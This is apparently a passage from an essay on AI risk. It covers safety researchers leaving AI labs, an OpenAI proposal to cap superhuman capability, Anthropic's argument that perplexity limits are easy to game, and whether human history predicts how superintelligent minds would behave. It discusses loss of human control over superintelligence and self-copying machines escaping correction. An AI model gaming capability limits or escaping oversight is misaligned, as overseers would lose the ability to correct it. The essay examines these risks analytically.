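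Some individuals have left AI developers. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Fortune (2026) lists Coxon's resignation alongside those of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. But Leike stayed in the industry and now works at Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, returned to join its board in the week Coxon resigned, while warning that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment.

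Bengio's letter urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies. One objection is that the most cautious researchers would leave and the companies would replace them with people who worried less. This is the selection argument applied to staff, and it implies that an organization could become more reckless even if no employee changed their mind. However, cautious people who stay lend the company their talent and reputation. Joseph Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos did not noticeably delay the atomic bomb, but hundreds of AI researchers leaving together might have more effect.

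### A limit that rivals could check

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal goes further than slowing development, because a company that could never show adequate safeguards would have to stop.

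An agreement like this needs a measure of ability that rivals can trust. Pachocki suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies toward reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. This training can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so companies could stay under the limit while their models became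 more powerful.

Kaplan's objection is technically reasonable, and publishing the figures was a useful step toward an agreement. But a dispute about measurement also lets both companies carry on in the meantime, whether or not either wants that.

Kaplan called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so inspectors could learn a good deal by watching data centers. They would have much more trouble detecting new algorithms, so counting computers would not be enough. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in ability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less computation than outsiders had estimated.

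## How far past behavior can be extrapolated to more capable minds

The limits Altman and Brockman proposed are for minds that nobody has observed. Anyone who predicts the behavior of an AI far above human ability, or of descendants far more intelligent than people today, has to reason from how people and animals have behaved. Jones and Smith did so when they appealed to human history, and Drake objected that nobody had the data. There are several reasons to share Drake's doubt, some much stronger than others.

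### Minds outside the measured range

Nearly all research on intelligence and conduct covers people within about three standard deviations of the average, or IQs between 55 and 145. The most exceptional group in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth begins at about 156, but it contains only 334 people. We can't tell from these data how far a correlation found in this range continues beyond it.

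In the Finnish crime data, men who scored 1 to 3 were 3.6 times as likely to have a felony conviction as men who scored 7 to 9. The two groups' averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart, so if the risk declines steadily, it falls by a factor of about 1.62 per standard deviation. A mind 20 standard deviations above average would then be more than 15,000 times less likely than an average man to commit a felony. But offending seemed to level off near the top of the Finnish scale. If the decline stops at two standard deviations above average, the same mind would be only about 2.6 times less likely. The two curves are nearly identical over the range where people can be measured, but their predictions for this mind differ by a factor of about 6,000.

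"Twenty standard deviations" may not mean anything, because an IQ score ranks a person against other people. The highest rank among eight billion people corresponds to a score of about 195, and there is nobody above that to compare with. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Rees and Livio suggest that future machines could surpass us intellectually by as much as we surpass a comb jelly. If so, comparing more and less intelligent people may tell us little about how such machines would behave, just as comparing quicker and slower comb jellies would teach a biologist nothing about marriage, law or the hydrogen bomb.

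Extrapolation is much less doubtful for modest increases in human intelligence. A rise of 15 IQ points would take someone from 115 to 130, and there are plenty of people at that level to study. The 50 points that tsvibt hopes for would take an average person to 150, near the upper limit of the evidence, and a gifted person from 150 to 200, where there is no evidence.

### Short records

The physicist and pacifist Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied wars up to 1945, thought the statistics fitted a model in which wars break out at random at a constant average rate. In this model, the sizes of wars follow a power law, a distribution in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. This is a much simpler account than that of optimists, who often cite the decline of war as a sign that people are learning restraint.

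In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Clauset (2019) tested Richardson's model on the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, and could not distinguish the record from what the model predicts. He explains power laws by imagining that American heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who walked past them in random order would see so many tiny people in a row that they could easily conclude there were no giants left.

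Clauset calls a war large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which puts it in the top quarter.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Chance could explain the apparent change in the last row. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) simulated histories in which the danger never changed, keeping the real wars' start dates but drawing each war's size at random from the historical sizes. About 62 percent of these histories contained a spell at least as quiet as the one since 1940. When he extended the simulations past 2003, he found that the quiet pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, that point would come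 only a few decades sooner. In the same model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of occurring in any century.

The 62 percent figure is a little unfair to the optimists because it counts quiet spells anywhere in the 181 years, while someone who predicted in 1945 that nuclear weapons would stop the great powers from fighting had named the period in advance. At the average rate for the whole record, we would expect about 8.5 large wars in 64 years, and there would be five or fewer by chance about 15 percent of the time. That is better evidence of a change, but it is still not strong evidence.

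Other studies do find a change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found shifts in the statistical pattern of battle deaths around 1910 and 1950, as well as in the 1830s and in 1994. The first two dates bracket the World Wars, which fits a temporary period of exceptional violence at least as well as it fits steady progress. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) found some evidence of a decline from 1947 onward, but none when using the raw sizes of wars. Researchers also disagree about whether to divide deaths by world population, as Pinker does. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to fall. He accepts that the danger of war may have changed since 1945, but thinks the change can't have been dramatic.

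The last few years weaken the case for a lasting peace. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) recorded eight armed conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records began in 1946. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold.

Nuclear peace is a harder record to interpret because there are no events to count. The last nuclear attack was 81 years ago (ABC News, *Nagasaki marks 81 years since atomic bomb*, 2026). If the yearly chance of another is a constant *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of *p* only if it would give the observed record a probability below 5 percent. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*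 (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have had no disasters. For 81 years without an attack, the upper limit on *p* is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent a year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of another 100 years without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 2% |

So the record could mean that leaders have learned to be careful, or that they have been lucky and will probably not stay lucky for another century.

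The rule gives only an upper limit, though, and it ignores everything people know about nuclear weapons except the number of quiet years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) explains that the rule also assumes independent trials, whereas one tense year may well lead to another. Experts who take other information into account mostly give lower figures. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1997 survey in which 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear use in combat by 2047 at 29 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year. The paper's own survey asked about a much bigger disaster, the killing of at least 10 million people by nuclear weapons before 2045. The median answer was 5 percent among 110 experts and 1 percent among 41 forecasters with excellent records. Experts can also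 be too pessimistic. In 2005, 79 of them gave a median chance of 20 percent for a nuclear attack within ten years, and none came.

There is no such record for mirror bacteria. Nobody has been able to make them, so *n* is zero and the rule sets no upper limit.

### Records that only survivors can read

Everyone living in Hawaii when James Cook arrived in 1778 had ancestors who had crossed thousands of kilometers of ocean. The people who stayed at home, and those whose boats sank, left no trace there. A visitor who judged humanity by the Hawaiians would overestimate both how willing people are to sail into the unknown and how often they succeed. Arguments from the history of human expansion have the same weakness, because only the people who spread have descendants in the new places.

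Bostrom applies this to the whole history of life. If life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where it began, anyone able to wonder about it would live on the remaining 0.1 percent and see a long record of success behind them. So we should expect a record like ours whether life's prospects are generally good or terrible.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show how far survivors can be misled by their own history. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of 1,000 civilizations has a 50 percent chance of meeting a catastrophe that only one in ten survives. About 500 never meet it, and about 50 meet it and survive. Only 9 percent of these 550 survivors have a catastrophe in their past, although it struck half of the original thousand. Anyone who took that 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. *Anthropic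 shadow* concludes that people systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen.

Thomas (2024) disagrees, arguing in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that histories nobody could have observed are essentially irrelevant to estimating risks, because we should base our beliefs on the evidence we actually have. *Against Anthropic Shadow* likewise accepts that survivors' estimates can be wrong on average, but denies that any individual survivor should correct for this. Much of the dispute seems to depend on whether our being alive counts as evidence. If it does, it suggests that the risk was low, since survival would otherwise have been surprising. If somebody was bound to survive somewhere, and we could only have been among the survivors, our survival tells us very little about the risk.

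The 81 years without nuclear war are fairly safe from this problem, whoever is right. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) thinks that even an all-out war between Russia and the United States would probably not cause extinction, so there would be people to record it. The problem is serious only for disasters that leave no survivors, such as the one tsvibt expects from AI.

Researchers can sometimes correct for the fact that we can only observe a past our species survived. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers cosmic events that would sterilize a planet. If these were common, most intelligent species would appear early in the universe's history, before such an event reached their planets. We appeared fairly late, so a habitable planet should face at most about one such event per billion years. This result is reassuring about dangers from space, but we can't use it to estimate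 how often a species destroys itself.

### Discoveries nobody can foresee

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of getting power from splitting atoms as "moonshine". Twelve years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Anyone predicting in 1933 how the great powers would behave in 1960 would have missed the most important fact about them, which was that they had nuclear weapons.

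The philosopher Karl Popper generalized from this kind of surprise in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what science will discover, since anyone who could fully describe tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history.

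Popper still thought some predictions about society were possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions. He objected to predicting the future from a trend, as though history had a direction of its own.

Bostrom thinks people can predict the future somewhat better than Popper's argument suggests. He proposes that if science and technology do not effectively stop, people will eventually acquire every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Physics can also show that a machine is possible long before anyone can build it, much as John von Neumann proved that a machine could copy itself. But Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean that anyone will use it. We can therefore partly foresee what tools our descendants will have, but whether they will hold back from using them may depend on discoveries we can't foresee, including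 how to change people's motives or check that a rival is keeping a promise.

### Minds that natural selection did not shape

Even an accurate record of past behavior can be a poor guide to the future if the cause of that behavior has gone. Rees and Livio argue that this may happen with aggression. Natural selection favored ancestors who competed successfully for food, mates and territory, and we inherited their dispositions. If machines deliberately design their successors, which Rees calls "secular intelligent design" in *Why First Contact Could Be With Artificial Life*, the process need not favor aggression. Machines might last for a billion years, "maybe leading quiet, contemplative lives", and we would see no sign of them.

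This is a good objection to the claim that all intelligent beings must want to expand because all living things have. It removes one reason to expect aggression but gives no reason to expect peace, and Rees and Livio claim only that machines "need not" be aggressive. They also think we would be unable to fathom such machines' motives, and if so, we could hardly be confident that the machines were contemplative. A machine can also get human motives without evolving them. Today's AI systems learn largely from text that people wrote, which contains plenty of examples of greed and rivalry.

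The main reply is that machines that copy themselves may be under selection again. The earth scientist Walton points out in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that Darwinian evolution can happen outside biology. It requires only differences between things, a way to pass those differences on, and some tendency for certain variants to do better than others. Software already comes in many versions, and developers keep the ones that work.

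Walton thinks that a machine, however careful, would find it very hard to keep its copies from varying over galactic distances. News takes up to 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so copies in different regions would soon know different things. Each copy would also have to adjust to local materials and energy to build the next. Walton concludes that an AI determined to escape evolution would have to refuse to expand at all.

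A machine that stays at home and never copies itself is not under selection, so Rees and Livio could be right that it would be purely contemplative. But as with families and uploads, any machines that multiplied would eventually outnumber it. Rees and Livio's suggestion can therefore explain an empty galaxy only if no machine anywhere has multiplied and spread.

Copying alone is not enough to bring selection back, however. If every copy is perfect and none of them learns anything, the copies do not differ in any way that selection could act on. Bostrom suggests a further precaution for minds that do learn and modify themselves. Before making a change, a mind could give a trusted copy the power to reverse it if the original would not have approved of the result. This might work well for minds in the same building, but it would work badly for a probe 5,000 light-years from its supervisor, because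 a correction would take at least 5,000 years to arrive.

Selection also favors whatever leaves the most copies, which doesn't have to be aggressive. Trees, for example, are under selection too. One reader objected to Walton that evolved creatures do what was useful in the past, and flying to the stars never was. Another thought living on the ocean floor would be easier than living in space. Walton answered that space is deadly for organisms but much less so for machines, some of which are already leaving the solar system. He is right about where machines can go. His argument gives much better grounds for expecting self-copying machines to keep spreading than for expecting them to be cruel, though a machine that takes all the available material could be disastrous without any cruelty.

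### What may hold at any level of intelligence

Some distant outcomes are easier to predict than nearer ones. Bostrom gives the example of a traveler whose position after one hour is hard to predict, but whose arrival within five hours is easy to predict. Similarly, if some pressures act on minds of every kind, we might be able to make a rough forecast even when we can't understand the minds themselves.

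Scarcity is a strong candidate for a condition that would persist among more capable minds, because it follows from physics. A civilization that spread in all directions at the speed of light would control a volume that grows with the cube of time. Between years 1,000 and 2,000 of its expansion, that volume would become 8 times as large, while a population that doubled every century would become 1,024 times as large. No amount of intelligence would let the population keep growing at that rate forever. But scarcity also depends on what minds want, and a fixed number of minds with modest wants might never run short.

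Rivalry requires at least two agents that want incompatible things and can affect one another. Greater intelligence alone doesn't remove it, as the game between the superpowers shows. A single mind with no equals would have no rivals, at least until copies of it began to disagree. Selection applies wherever minds copy themselves imperfectly or change after copying, whatever they think about it.

The difficulty of reaching and enforcing agreements is the most likely of these pressures to change, but some of it comes from the situation people are in. Bostrom imagines a million people who would all like a certain way of life to survive into the far future. Each correctly sees that their own contribution would make almost no difference and spends the money on something else, so the way of life disappears. Better reasoning doesn't remove this problem, because nobody has misjudged their own contribution.

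But many of the obstacles to cooperation come from not knowing whether to trust someone, and intelligent machines may be able to reduce them. Bostrom suggests that auditors could inspect a mind directly and certify what it is like, or that minds could commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance. The United States and the Soviet Union could only watch for each other's nuclear tests. Inspecting Stalin's intentions might not have reassured Truman, but two governments that both wanted a world without the bomb could have confirmed it this way. Better evidence about other minds is perhaps the best reason to hope that more capable minds would show more restraint than history suggests, even if their motives were no kinder.

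### The same doubts about hopeful trends

tsvibt's trend toward longer lives, more liberty and less war is an extrapolation from history, and so is Sumner's trend toward better ethics. Sumner's covers countries whose average test scores rose by perhaps 30 points in a century, which is a tiny step toward a mind that surpasses us as we surpass a comb jelly. Clauset's results cast doubt on the part of tsvibt's trend that concerns war. And Bostrom aimed his example of the dead planets at optimists, whom he calls "Panglossian", after the incurably cheerful philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide*. He agrees that lives have become longer and societies richer and more knowledgeable. Some of that may have been luck, he argues, and even if it was inevitable, nothing guarantees that it will continue.

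The causes of progress may also disappear. Governments may have given ordinary people more rights partly because they needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers. An AI that could do all the work would remove that reason, just as deliberate design might remove the old reason for aggression.

Even if neither side can use history as evidence, we shouldn't treat the chances as equal when one exception is enough for restraint to fail. Suppose we know nothing about the probability *q* that each of *N* actors holds back, so we treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance that all of them hold back is the average of *q*ᴺ over that range, which is 1/(*N* + 1). That is 50 percent for one actor, about 9 percent for ten, and about 1 percent for a hundred.

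The same calculation favors the optimists when one refusal is enough. If a dangerous project needed the help of all ten actors, the chance that every one of them agreed would also be about 9 percent. Total ignorance about what capable minds want is therefore alarming for self-replicating probes, which anyone can launch alone, and rather comforting for projects that everyone must join. (Treating all values of *q* as equally likely is itself an assumption. Someone who thinks intelligence restrains either every mind or none would get about the same answer for ten actors as for one.)

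### Extrapolating causes

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that workers could not stay prosperous for long, because higher incomes would lead to more surviving children and the extra workers would drive wages down again. This was a reasonable account of most of history until then, but it failed for the next two centuries. Economies grew faster than populations, and people who could afford large families began to choose small ones.

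Bostrom points out that Malthus could still be right about minds that copy themselves instantly, because slow human reproduction and our limited interest in having children would no longer protect wages. Extrapolating from only the last two centuries would miss this, just as extrapolating from only the centuries before would have given the wrong prediction for 1900. Someone who understood the cause could have got both right by asking how fast a population was able and willing to grow compared with its economy.

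That suggests extrapolating a past pattern only where there is reason to think its cause still operates. This means identifying the cause, working out what it depends on, and checking whether the new minds would provide it.

| Past pattern | Probable cause | Where it should still operate |
|---|---|---|
| People keep agreements with regular partners | Cheating costs them later cooperation | Among rough equals, but not for an agent that others cannot hurt |
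| Parents make sacrifices for their children | Evolved attachment | In people with amplified intelligence, unless they edit it out, but not automatically in AI |
| Living things spread into new places | Variants that spread leave more descendants | Wherever minds copy themselves with variation |
| Many people have small families | Children take years of work, and contraception is easy | Among humans, but not among minds that can copy themselves at once |

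Under this rule, some historical evidence is more useful than a general distrust of history would suggest. We can learn something about a superintelligence from experiments with students, if the superintelligence has partners who can punish it. Other evidence is less useful than it looks. A thousand years of conquest by kings who wanted glory for their families is poor evidence about a mind with neither family nor pride, unless rivals would force it to behave as the kings did.

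A past pattern is hard to extrapolate when nobody knows its cause. Clauset calls the steadiness of war a "profound mystery", since the world's population, technology and number of countries have all changed enormously while the pattern of wars between states apparently has not. One possibility he raises is that Europe became more peaceful as other regions became less so, and the two changes happened to cancel out. Without knowing the cause, we can extrapolate only over short periods and to similar actors. Richardson's model may be a fair guide to wars between states over the next few decades, because similar governments will be deciding whether to fight, but it gives no reason to expect that machines would also fight one large war every eight years.
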